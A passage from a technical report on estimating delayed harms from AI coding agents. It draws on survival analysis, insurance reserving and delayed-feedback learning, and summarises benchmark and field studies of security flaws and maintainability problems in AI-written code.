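| Flawed changes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Mean delay before discovery | 121 days | 1,501 days |
| Flaws found by day 45, on average | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Flaws found by day 90 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Flaws found by day 365 | 9 | 19 |
| Flaws in total | 10 | 100 |

On day 90 the two records look the same, but agent A has left about 7 undiscovered flaws and agent B about 97. A clean record wouldn't distinguish them either, since each agent has about a 5% chance of producing one.

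Medical statisticians meet this problem in cure models, which divide patients into those who will never relapse and those who eventually will. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain that researchers can estimate the cured share only if they follow patients past the point at which every uncured patient would have relapsed. If the study ends earlier, a patient who is still well may be cured or may not have relapsed yet, and the data look the same either way. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Enrolling more patients does not solve it, because the missing information lies in the years after the study ended.

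The usual error is to overestimate the share of patients who are cured, according to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026). One cause is that researchers see the survival curve flatten and assume the relapses are over. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns against judging this by eye. An agent can likewise go a few months without a new failure while hundreds of flaws remain.

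The error in early estimates is hard to correct for because its size and direction vary. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later date. The early estimates of mean survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, and nobody could have predicted in which direction.

An exponential curve never reaches 100%, so the observer has to decide how many missing cases to tolerate. Silva-Resende and colleagues calculate how long a study must run before all but a chosen small share of the uncured patients have relapsed. The same calculation with the archive curve and a 5% tolerance gives 1,501 × ln 20, or about 4,500 days. That is more than 12 years, far longer than anyone will keep using the same AI model. For harms this slow, an estimate of *p* has to draw on evidence besides the agent's own record.

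### How insurers estimate claims that nobody has reported

Insurers face this problem every year, because the law requires them to hold money for claims they expect from past events but have not yet received. They call these claims IBNR, for "incurred but not reported". *The Actuary and IBNR* (Bornhuetter and Ferguson, 1972) compares two ways of estimating them.

The first method, which actuaries now call the chain-ladder method, scales up the claims reported so far. In the worked example, the claims known at the end of a year eventually grow to 1.65 times that amount. The latest year has $4.25 million in known claims, so the insurer sets aside another 65% of that, or $2.76 million.

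The second method, now called the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, starts with the total the insurer expected before any claims came in, which in the example is $7.6 million, based on the premiums. A growth factor of 1.65 means that 1/1.65 of the total, or 60.6%, has normally arrived by the end of the first year. The estimate of claims still to come is therefore 39.4% of $7.6 million, or $2.99 million. The two methods give similar answers because most of the claims are already in.

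The Bornhuetter-Ferguson and chain-ladder methods diverge when almost nothing has been reported. Suppose that experience with similar agents leads a company to expect 10 vulnerabilities in the 10,000 changes. By day 90, people should have found 2.9% of them, or about 0.3 vulnerabilities, but they have found none. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method predicts that 10 × (1 − 0.029), or about 9.7, are still hidden. The chain-ladder method multiplies the number reported by 1/0.029, or about 34, so it predicts that none are hidden.

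A single report would have raised the chain-ladder estimate from 0 hidden flaws to 33 but left the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate at 9.7. The chain-ladder method estimates the overall level of harm entirely from the reports, so with few reports it mostly amplifies chance variation. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method bases the level on prior expectation and uses past data only to work out how much should have surfaced by now. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advise using expected losses when data are thin or the line of business is new, because the reserve shouldn't depend on the presence or absence of a few large claims.

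The figure of 9.7 is mostly the number the company put in, and the method would still predict it if the agent were flawless. A Bayesian calculation partly addresses this by using the record to revise the expectation. Suppose the company is very unsure of the total and uses an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, which makes totals of 2 or 25 both quite plausible. After 90 clean days, the expected number of hidden flaws is about 7.5, so even a company this unsure of its starting figure should not revise it very far.

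But the choice of starting belief can matter a great deal. Winkler and colleagues compared several starting beliefs that statisticians regard as neutral. After 10 trials without a failure, the upper bounds on the failure rate ranged from almost zero to 24%. The researchers recommend stating what one knew beforehand instead of trying to look objective. For a coding agent, that prior knowledge could be the flaw rate of its predecessor or of the people who wrote the surrounding code.

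The company can also test its expectation as time passes. If 10 was right, people should find about two of the flaws by day 365, with a 15% chance of finding none. The chance that the record is still clean would not fall to 5% until about day 580.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson also show how quickly a small misjudgement of the delay grows in an expanding business. In their example, late claims rise from 10% of premiums one year to 11.5% the next, and an insurer following a simple rule would set aside 11.5% for the third year, or $1.95 million. But if the rate rose because old claims were taking longer to develop, the slower pattern applies to all the newer policies too. With business growing by 30% a year, the insurer needs $3.04 million. Likewise, if an agent's oldest flaws surface later than expected, the company should also lower *F* for every newer change, and these will be most of the changes.

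### What the delay costs a learning algorithm

A company might hope an algorithm can learn from experience which agent to use. Joulani, György and Szepesvári studied algorithms that repeatedly choose among several options and receive the results late in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013). They measured performance by regret, the difference between what the algorithm earned and what the best single option would have earned.

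If each option's results follow fixed odds, delay adds to the regret without multiplying it. For each inferior option, the added regret is at most the loss per use times the largest number of results outstanding at once. If two coding agents have flaw rates of 1% and 2% and work at 111 changes a day, with a mean delay of 1,501 days, around 170,000 results can be outstanding. The bound is then about 1,700 extra flaws. An agent that works ten times as fast can cause ten times as many before the results arrive, because discovery takes the same number of days.

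If the odds can shift in any way, as when attackers adapt, delay multiplies the regret. Joulani and colleagues' method runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, and each copy waits for its last result before it chooses again. With 99 results outstanding, it needs 100 copies, and each copy learns from a hundredth of the choices. For a typical algorithm, whose regret grows as the square root of the number of choices, total regret is ten times as high as it would be without delay.

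These are upper limits, and in most settings the researchers could not rule out a better method. Later work gives the same general picture when the odds are fixed. In *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the mean delay again appears as a separate, added term. Han proved in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) that in some problems with many options, every learner must suffer a loss that grows with the delay.

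Han's setting is also closer to software. Joulani and colleagues assumed that the delay does not depend on the result, but in software a flawed change produces a vulnerability report late and a sound change never produces one. Han allows the delay to depend on the result and to be infinite, and the reports do not identify the choice that caused them. Han's algorithm can learn without receiving any results from the best option. How much delay hurts its performance depends on how long bad results from the other options take to arrive.

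People can also get some of the results early. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) studied a learner whose labels (here, whether a change is flawed) arrive late or not at all. The amount it can learn is proportional to the number of examples times the share of labels that arrive in time, which is another form of the effective record size. Immediately revealing the labels of *B* randomly chosen examples adds *B* to this product.

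If a team picked 300 of the 10,000 changes at random and examined them thoroughly enough to catch every flaw, a clean result would raise the effective record size from 294 to about 585. Those 300 examinations would provide as much evidence as waiting three months on the other 9,700 changes. If the examinations caught only half of the flaws, the effective size would rise to about 440. The team has to choose at random, because examining the simplest changes would teach it little about the rest. Gaikwad's proof also assumes that the learner knows how to interpret a missing label, which in practice means knowing *F*.

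### How far the assumptions hold

The figure of 294 holds only if the changes are independent, but an agent that makes a mistake once may well make it again. Suppose the 10,000 changes fall into 500 groups of 20, and each group is either sound or has the same flaw in all 20 changes. If people discover the copies separately, each flawed group has 20 chances to be discovered, and the upper bound rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%. If instead nobody recognises the mistake until a new technique exposes all 20 copies together, the record amounts to only 500 trials, and the bound is about 20%.

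Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that flaws are sometimes discovered in bursts, after someone describes a new class of flaw or releases a new tool. They thought it reasonable to assume independence for thousands of flaws by many programmers in 11 projects, but that assumption is harder to defend for the work of one model.

The curve also assumes that people search equally hard everywhere and at all times. Using Chromium's mean of 758 days instead of 1,501 lowers the upper bound to 0.5%, and using the network tool tcpdump's mean of 3,169 days raises it to 2.1%. If AI search reduced the mean delay to 150 days, the effective record size would be about 2,480 and the bound 0.12%, so the wait before review may shorten as search improves. In a private program that nobody searches, *F* stays near zero and a clean record is almost no evidence about hidden flaws.

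Even for the projects in the archive, the curve probably overstates somewhat how quickly developers fix flaws. It predicts that they would have fixed 11.7% of flaws by day 188, but they had fixed 10%. If it is off by the same proportion in the first 90 days, the effective record size is closer to 250. The mean lifetime of the flaws fixed each year also rose by about 43 days a year, so a figure based on past repairs may already be too low.

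*F* also leaves out flaws that never entered the archive, which could cause a larger error. If half of all flaws never reach the public record, *F* levels off at 0.5, the effective record size drops to 147, and the upper bound doubles to 2%. These unrecorded flaws do no damage if nobody finds them, but an attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

The same average delay can also come from a mixture of fast and slow harms. Suppose half of all flaws take 100 days to find on average and the other half take 2,902, so the overall mean is still 1,501. The effective record size is then 1,780, which gives a bound of 0.17% instead of 1%. This bound is valid only if the new agent's flaws are also half fast and half slow. If the mix is unknown, each kind needs its own bound, which is 0.09% for the fast flaws and 2% for the slow ones.

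Insurers separate their business for the same reason. Bornhuetter and Ferguson warn that combined figures for private and commercial motor insurance mislead if the commercial part, where claims develop more slowly, is growing faster. They also quote a colleague who compared insurance data to a crumbly cake, which you can slice in one direction but not in several at once. An organisation that keeps a separate record for every type of harm will soon have too few cases in each.

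The hardest assumption to check is that the delay has nothing to do with how often harm occurs. Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs*, note that all existing trial methods make this assumption for simplicity. It may well be wrong for coding agents, because better models and tests should remove the obvious flaws first, leaving those that are hardest to notice. Suppose a new agent introduces a tenth as many flaws as the old one, but each takes ten times as long to find. Its 10,000 clean changes would have an effective record size of only 30, and the upper bound on its flaw rate would be 10%, compared with 1% for the old agent, which is worse.

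## Controlled experiments on AI-written code that passes its tests

Experiments can reveal delayed harm sooner. Researchers can give an AI agent tasks where they already know what is likely to go wrong, then check for that flaw as soon as the agent finishes. They can also simulate months of maintenance in a few hours by asking the agent for one new feature after another.

### Working code with a known flaw inside

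Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, they took the program in its flawed state, removed the code around the flaw, and described, without mentioning security, what the missing code should do. An AI agent then had to write that code. In a third of the tasks the agent filled in individual functions, in another third it rewrote whole files, and in the rest it rebuilt a larger part of the program.

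Once the agent stopped, the researchers ran two sets of tests that it had never seen. The functional tests checked that the program did its job, and the security tests attacked the running program in the way the original flaw had allowed. The researchers had first checked both sets on known code. The original, flawed program had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired program had to pass both.

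| Model | Code works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

Claude Fable 5 wrote code that passed the functional tests for 410 of the 450 tasks, but 297 of those solutions (72%) failed the security tests.

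In one task, the agent had to write a tool that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The settings are in YAML, a common text format, and the usual YAML library has a default reader that will create any program object the file names. A malicious file can use this to write to the server's disk or contact an attacker's machine. Kimi-K3 used the default reader. It wrote 33 checks of its own, none of which included a hostile file, and found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. Its tool passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four attacks on it succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe reader, and their tools passed all the functional tests and resisted all four attacks.

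Agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts were both working and secure. The defence there is often a single check that careful programmers include anyway, such as making sure a list isn't empty before reading from it. Agents did worst where the defence depends on an unstated policy, such as which data a response may reveal, and fewer than 1% of those attempts met both criteria.

The reminder in the last column was one sentence asking for code "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". It raised the secure share by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models and hardly changed how often their code worked. But most solutions were still insecure or broken with the reminder, and flaws that depend on an unstated policy were almost as common as before.

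At least one of the six models wrote working, secure code for 198 of the tasks, and none did for the other 252. The best single model succeeded on 113. Wu and colleagues infer that having a second model review the first model's code would catch more flaws. That is plausible, but avoiding a flaw when writing code is a different task from spotting it in another model's code.

These percentages are not flaw rates for ordinary work. Every task comes from a place where human developers left a vulnerability, so the original code would score zero for security. The researchers also favoured vulnerabilities that needed large repairs in large programs. Some agents reproduced the published code from memory, including the flaw, which could not happen in a new program. But the results could also understate flaws, because the security tests check for only one known flaw per task and would miss any others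 the agent had added.

The setting is otherwise fairly realistic. The programs are real, with a median of 70,000 lines, and the agents could build and run them. But nobody reviewed the code, and many companies would at least have run a security scanner before accepting it. The experiment measures defects at delivery, and no attacker has used them to harm anyone.

Existing code can also lead an agent to write less secure code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 20% when it filled in functions to 31% when it rebuilt a larger part of the program. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap makes an agent more likely to recreate the flawed original. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies how the security of surrounding code affects what agents write, and concludes that they spread existing vulnerabilities.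 If so, an undiscovered flaw in a codebase can lead agents to add more.

### Which check exposes the flaw

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, put code from AI agents through four levels of checks:

- **Level 0:** The code has no syntax errors.
- **Level 1:** It passes the available functional tests.
- **Level 2:** A security scanner called Bandit finds no serious problem.
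- **Level 3:** A formula estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the code, and the score stays below 15.

A run counts as a silent failure if it passes levels 0 and 1, fails level 2 or 3, and a person reading the code confirms a real weakness. The researchers collected 1,030 runs of seven agent systems on Python tasks. The checks flagged 252 runs, and manual review confirmed 170 of those as silent failures.

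In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from text supplied by an outside user. An attacker could add a second command to the text, and the program would run it. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests used only harmless text, so the code passed them, but the scanner flagged the call.

The level 3 formula adds up points for danger signs. If the outside text in this example came from a web request, it would add 4 points. The system command is worth 10, multiplied by 1.5 because outside text is present and by 1.3 because this is the weakness the agent was supposed to repair. The original flaw adds another 10 because it is still there. The total would be 33.5, minus 2 points for each kind of safeguard, such as the length limit. Nobody carries out an attack, so a high score is a reason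 to look closer but doesn't prove that an attack would work.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task needed, and in 36 it added one that was too weak. In the other 52, it introduced a new vulnerability. The four systems, out of seven, that divided the work among several agents produced 115 of the silent failures. In at least 87 of those 115, a reviewing agent had let the flaw through. In one case, the planning agent left out the rule that users may open files only in a certain folder, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the result after checking that every feature was there.

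That doesn't show how often reviewing agents miss flaws, because the 170 exclude any flaws the agents caught and had repaired. The figure of 170 out of 1,030 isn't a failure rate either, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find more varieties of failure. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the study's numbers may not apply to current agents. Its account of how a flaw gets past each check is more useful than those numbers.

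### Whether newer models write safer code

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) compared 32 models released between February 2024 and August 2026. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 small tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. As in the larger benchmark, the instructions did not mention security, and the researchers ran both functional tests and attacks on the programs.

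Among OpenAI's models, the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to about 10% with GPT-5, and was 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol produced working but vulnerable code in 64% of the tasks that Wu and colleagues set. The agent software around the model may explain part of that gap, but most of it probably comes from the choice of tasks. Neither 13% nor 64% can be used as the flaw rate for a real codebase.

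Google's results show how visible quality can improve while hidden flaws persist:

| Result on the first attempt | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the functional tests | 31% | 6% |
| Works but is vulnerable | 31% | 28% |
| Works and is secure | 38% | 66% |

The newer model is clearly better, and a working program from it is less likely to be vulnerable. But a team that counted only visible failures would have seen them drop by four fifths and missed that the share of programs with a hidden flaw barely changed. This is some evidence that better models remove the obvious problems first, though OpenAI's figures show that this doesn't always happen.

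New model versions can also bring back old weaknesses or add new ones. In one task, code from earlier models searched for the user's text exactly as typed. Code from the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the text as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. An attacker could then submit a pattern that ties up the server. A clean record from the older version would not have revealed this flaw. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security checks after every change of model.

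Almost every model, old or new, had trouble preventing log injection, in which an attacker forges an entry in a program's log by putting a line break in a message. The models come from seven companies, so a team that uses one company's model to review code written by another's could still miss the flaw.

A team could ask the model to repair its own code, but the repairs can introduce new problems. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four Claude models 26 short programming tasks and checked the results with two security scanners. The scanners reported no problems in 31% to 54% of the first drafts. The model then received a list of problems and rewrote the code. When the list included the scanners' own findings, the scanners reported no problems in 65% to 75% of the programs after the rewrite. But 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced at least one type of problem that the first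 draft did not have.

Surikov did not run functional tests, so a repair could have passed the scan by removing the feature. Scanners also miss many weaknesses. In an earlier experiment that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, one of the same scanners found the expected weakness in 18% of code samples, while people who read the code found it in 74%.

### Code that other people have to extend

Technical debt needs another kind of experiment, because it makes work harder for whoever changes the code next. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a small recipe-finding web application and submitted 76 solutions. About half of the solutions came from people using AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor.

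In the second stage, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to add another feature without AI help. If AI assistance had left the code harder to work with, the people who inherited it should have taken longer or produced worse code.

| Measure in the second stage | Inherited AI-assisted code | Inherited code from people working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
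| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Code that the tests exercise (median) | 70% | 70% |
| How productive participants felt (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though a further analysis suggested slightly better code quality when the first developer was a habitual AI user. Developers with AI assistants had finished the first stage about 31% sooner, and there was no consistent sign that the assistance had made the code harder for the next developer to maintain.

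But the trial could easily have missed a moderate harm. Its second stage had 75 people, short of the target of at least 128, which gave it a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The uncertainty range for the effect on completion time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so a slowdown of about a fifth is still possible. Nearly half of all participants took breaks or stopped and resumed later, and many of their times are their own estimates.

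Only the second stage used random assignment. In the first, the researchers gave AI assistants to people who already liked using them, and this group included more beginners in Java, the language of the task. If anything, that should have biased the results against the AI-assisted code.

Among people who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made at least one complicated function worse, compared with 31% in the other group. But they also simplified such functions more often, 20% against 9%, and the two groups' overall quality scores were almost the same.

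Most participants said the work resembled their own jobs. But the application had only about 2,500 lines, and each solution went through one round of further work, so the trial could not show whether small amounts of extra maintenance work build up over years. The trial ended in January 2025, and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. It is good evidence that developers working closely with the assistants of that time did not create a large maintenance problem, but weak evidence about agents that write whole changes alone.

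### When an agent inherits the code

Newer experiments often replace the second developer with an agent, which makes it much easier to run many comparisons. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses pairs of linked changes, in which an agent builds the second change on a first one written by either a person or an agent. Across several leading models, agents did worse on the second change when the first was written by an agent.

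In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan and Wu (2026) reconstructed 100 sequences of three changes from 50 real Python projects. They had the agent make each later change twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier work and once from its own. They concluded that the debt agents left behind was mainly inherited code that already failed earlier tests, and that code being harder to maintain played a smaller part.

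That explanation is fairly encouraging for catching the problem early. A team that has a test for a feature can find out on the first day that it is broken, whereas it may take months to notice that code has become awkward to change. But the experiment used hidden tests that the researchers had checked carefully, and a team with few tests would get no such warning.

It is also uncertain whether the difficulties agents have with code are a good guide to the difficulties people would have. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on closely matched versions of code and found that the principles that help human maintainers appear to help agents too. The paper calls this a small piece of evidence and does not establish whether the benefits accumulate over a project's lifetime.

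### Agents that keep extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of accumulation with 36 programming problems of three to eight stages each, 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. It then has to add support for other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it later.

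At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not its earlier conversation. The researchers run hidden tests and measure two aspects of code quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated:

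mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Complexity here is roughly the number of points where a function can branch, plus one. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100, or 200, and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent adds five branches and 44 lines to the large function, its mass becomes 25 × √144, or 300, and erosion rises to 0.6. If it puts the same code in a new function instead, erosion falls to about 0.45, though both versions could pass the same tests.

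None of the fifteen models tested solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is harsh because the tests for each stage include all the earlier ones, so one early mistake can cause failure at every later stage. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% when only the tests for the new requirements are counted.

Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions grew from about 4 to 24. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent repeated nearly identical code for seven options. The average cost of completing a stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last. Some of that increase would have happened anyway because the programs had grown, so the figure doesn't show how much of it came from poor structure.

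Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 human-maintained Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, but the researchers report that it grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. The comparison of growth rates is less reliable because a stage of the benchmark and a sampled change in a real project don't involve equal amounts of work.

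Newer OpenAI models produced better-structured code, with average erosion falling from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5. Among Anthropic's models, erosion rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. All these models predate the summer of 2026, and later ones may do better.

Other benchmarks also let an agent's mistakes accumulate. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates fell from 80% to 38% in EvoClaw, which chains an agent's changes across 98 milestones. SWE-CI also keeps the agent's earlier changes, but it uses public projects, so a model may have seen the real solutions in training.

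High erosion is not itself a harm. It may or may not predict slower work or more failures, and it may have no practical effect if nobody needs to change the program again. The benchmark also leaves out much of what keeps real projects in order. The agents had no existing test suite to run, and no colleague asked them to clean up the code before moving on.

Instructions can replace some of that discipline. Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid a list of wasteful habits lowered its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and each stage cost about 11% more. In most cases the code started out cleaner and then deteriorated at much the same rate as without the instructions. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code became cleaner between the first stage and the last.

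## Studies of AI-written code after it has been deployed

An experiment ends when the agent stops work, but in a real project people go on to merge the code, depend on it and change it for their own reasons, and the project's history records what they do. AI tools often sign their changes, so researchers can identify those changes and track what happened to them. Several groups have done this, following the code for between three days and more than nine months.

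### Warnings in 302,600 commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom*, by Yue Liu and colleagues, covers 302,579 AI-written commits (saved changes) in 6,299 public projects on GitHub. The researchers counted a commit as AI-written if its account, email address or author name belonged to an AI tool, or if its description credited one as co-author. They checked 99 of these commits by hand and found a genuine AI tool signature in all of them. The method misses AI-written code that a developer pasted in without a label, and some of the commits it counts as AI-written contain human edits.

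Liu and colleagues then used static analysis, in which a program checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. They ran three such programs on the versions of every changed file from before and after the commit. If a warning appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, they counted it as an issue the commit had introduced. They counted warnings that disappeared as fixed issues.

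The researchers found 484,366 introduced issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Typical examples are unused variables and instructions to ignore every error. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, such as references to something that doesn't exist, and 4.7% were security issues. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, but those that did introduced 17.5 on average.

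The AI-written commits also fixed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The counting rules slightly favour fixes, because a new warning counted only if it was on a changed line, while a vanished warning counted anywhere in the file. This could explain the surplus of fixed smells, which is under 2%, but not the surplus of introduced security issues.

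Finally, the researchers looked for each issue in the latest version of its project:

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present | Share still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 105,364 | 22.7% |

The share of issues still present does not fall as the issues get older, as it would if developers removed them at a steady rate. Nearly four fifths of the youngest issues were already gone. Perhaps developers remove most issues within weeks and leave the rest indefinitely. But each row of the table contains different commits, often from different projects, and the researchers checked for each issue only once, so the table can't show how any one group of issues shrank over time.

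A few commits with hundreds of issues each could also skew the figures in a whole row. To test their method, Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand, probably from a small number of commits. Their published error rates imply that 48 of the 99 had survived, about twice the overall survival rate.

An issue also counts as resolved if somebody deleted or rewrote the file that contained it, so the 77.3% of issues that disappeared include an unknown number that nobody ever noticed. Liu and colleagues did not include a human comparison because developers often use AI without saying so, which makes it hard to find commits that are certainly human. They cite earlier research in which smells in human-written code also lingered for a long time, so the 22.7% of issues that remained could be better or worse than the share that remains in human-written code.

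### Why a warning is not a latent harm

Anyone could have found these 484,366 issues on the day of the commit by running three widely available programs, so they were not hidden in the way latent harms are. If an issue is still there nine months later, either nobody ran the program that detects it or nobody thought the warning worth acting on. The survival figures therefore measure how thoroughly projects fix such issues, not how long the issues take to detect.

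Most of the warnings will probably never lead to any harm. The researchers' own check found that about one in seven was a false alarm, and others flagged minor problems such as unused variables, which only distract the next reader. Some warnings pointed to serious bugs. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin added a line that used a variable called `cache` without defining it, so the function would fail whenever anyone called it. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In a Microsoft project, GitHub's Copilot wrote code that inserted a table name supplied by the user into a database query, which could have let an attacker run commands on the database. That code stayed in the project for several weeks.

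Static analysis also cannot find many of the defects that stay hidden. It can detect a dangerous command, but it cannot detect that a program shows a file to a user who should not see it. Agents did worst on this kind of flaw in the laboratory, and a project could clear every warning without fixing any such flaws.

Warnings might still be useful as an early indicator, meaning a measurement taken soon after an action to predict later harm. To find out, researchers would have to check whether commits with many warnings later cause more vulnerabilities or slower work, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

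### A brief gain in speed

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for a slowdown in work on 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption from when a Cursor settings file first appeared in the project's repository. They compared the change in each project with the change over the same months in 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor.

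In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55% more commits. They made 14.5% more commits in the second month, and after that the gain in speed disappeared. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high for the six months the researchers tracked.

This looks like a delayed harm, with a quick benefit followed by a lasting drawback. A second analysis supports part of that account, finding that across all the projects, a rise in warnings or complexity in one month led to fewer added lines in the next. The study estimates that 42% more complexity would reduce the following month's output by about 22%.

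The rise in complexity and warnings isn't enough to cancel the early gain in speed. Hao He and colleagues calculate that either would have had to rise several times over to do so, which they consider unlikely. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in speed continued in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, so the later slowdown may have come more from developers abandoning the tool than from the code they had written with it.

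The extra complexity also came largely from the projects having more code. After the researchers allowed for size, Cursor projects were about 9% more complex than comparable ones, with no significant difference in warnings. The typical project was small, with a median of three contributors, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The study is fairly good evidence that AI adoption left these projects with larger and somewhat more complicated code, but weaker evidence that the added complexity later slowed anyone down.

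### A company that doubled its output

Hao He also led *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed code change that is normally reviewed before it is merged into the main code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

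The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer produced 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then about 90% of pull requests had a label marking them as AI-written. The company's total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half, and review changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
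|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. One would expect that share to rise if less human review had let more bad code through. This is probably the best available evidence that a company can double its output with AI and cut human review without its code quality suddenly collapsing.

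The study's revert rate is much weaker evidence about delayed harm. The researchers divided each month's reverts by all of that month's pull requests, rather than following each change for a fixed period to see whether anyone reversed it. When output is growing, this makes late reverts look rarer than they are. Suppose developers eventually revert 2% of changes, always three months later, and output grows by 10% a month, which roughly triples it in a year, as happened here. Each month's reverts are then of changes made when output was 25% lower, so the measured rate is 1.5% instead of 2%.

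The measure also doesn't link a revert to the change it undid, so it can't show whether developers reverted AI-written changes more often than others. Developers usually revert a change because it has visibly broken something. If someone finds a security flaw a year later, other code has usually come to depend on the change, so the natural response is a small repair rather than a revert.

Hao He and colleagues also looked for repairs, but only within 7 or 14 days. After an AI-written pull request, its author was somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but also more likely to open a new feature, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two increases. At the rate seen in the vulnerability archive, people would find fewer than 1% of security flaws within 14 days. Even among ordinary Linux bugs, half lasted more than eight months. AI-written pull requests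 rose most steeply after November 2025, so many had been in use for less than six months when the data ended.

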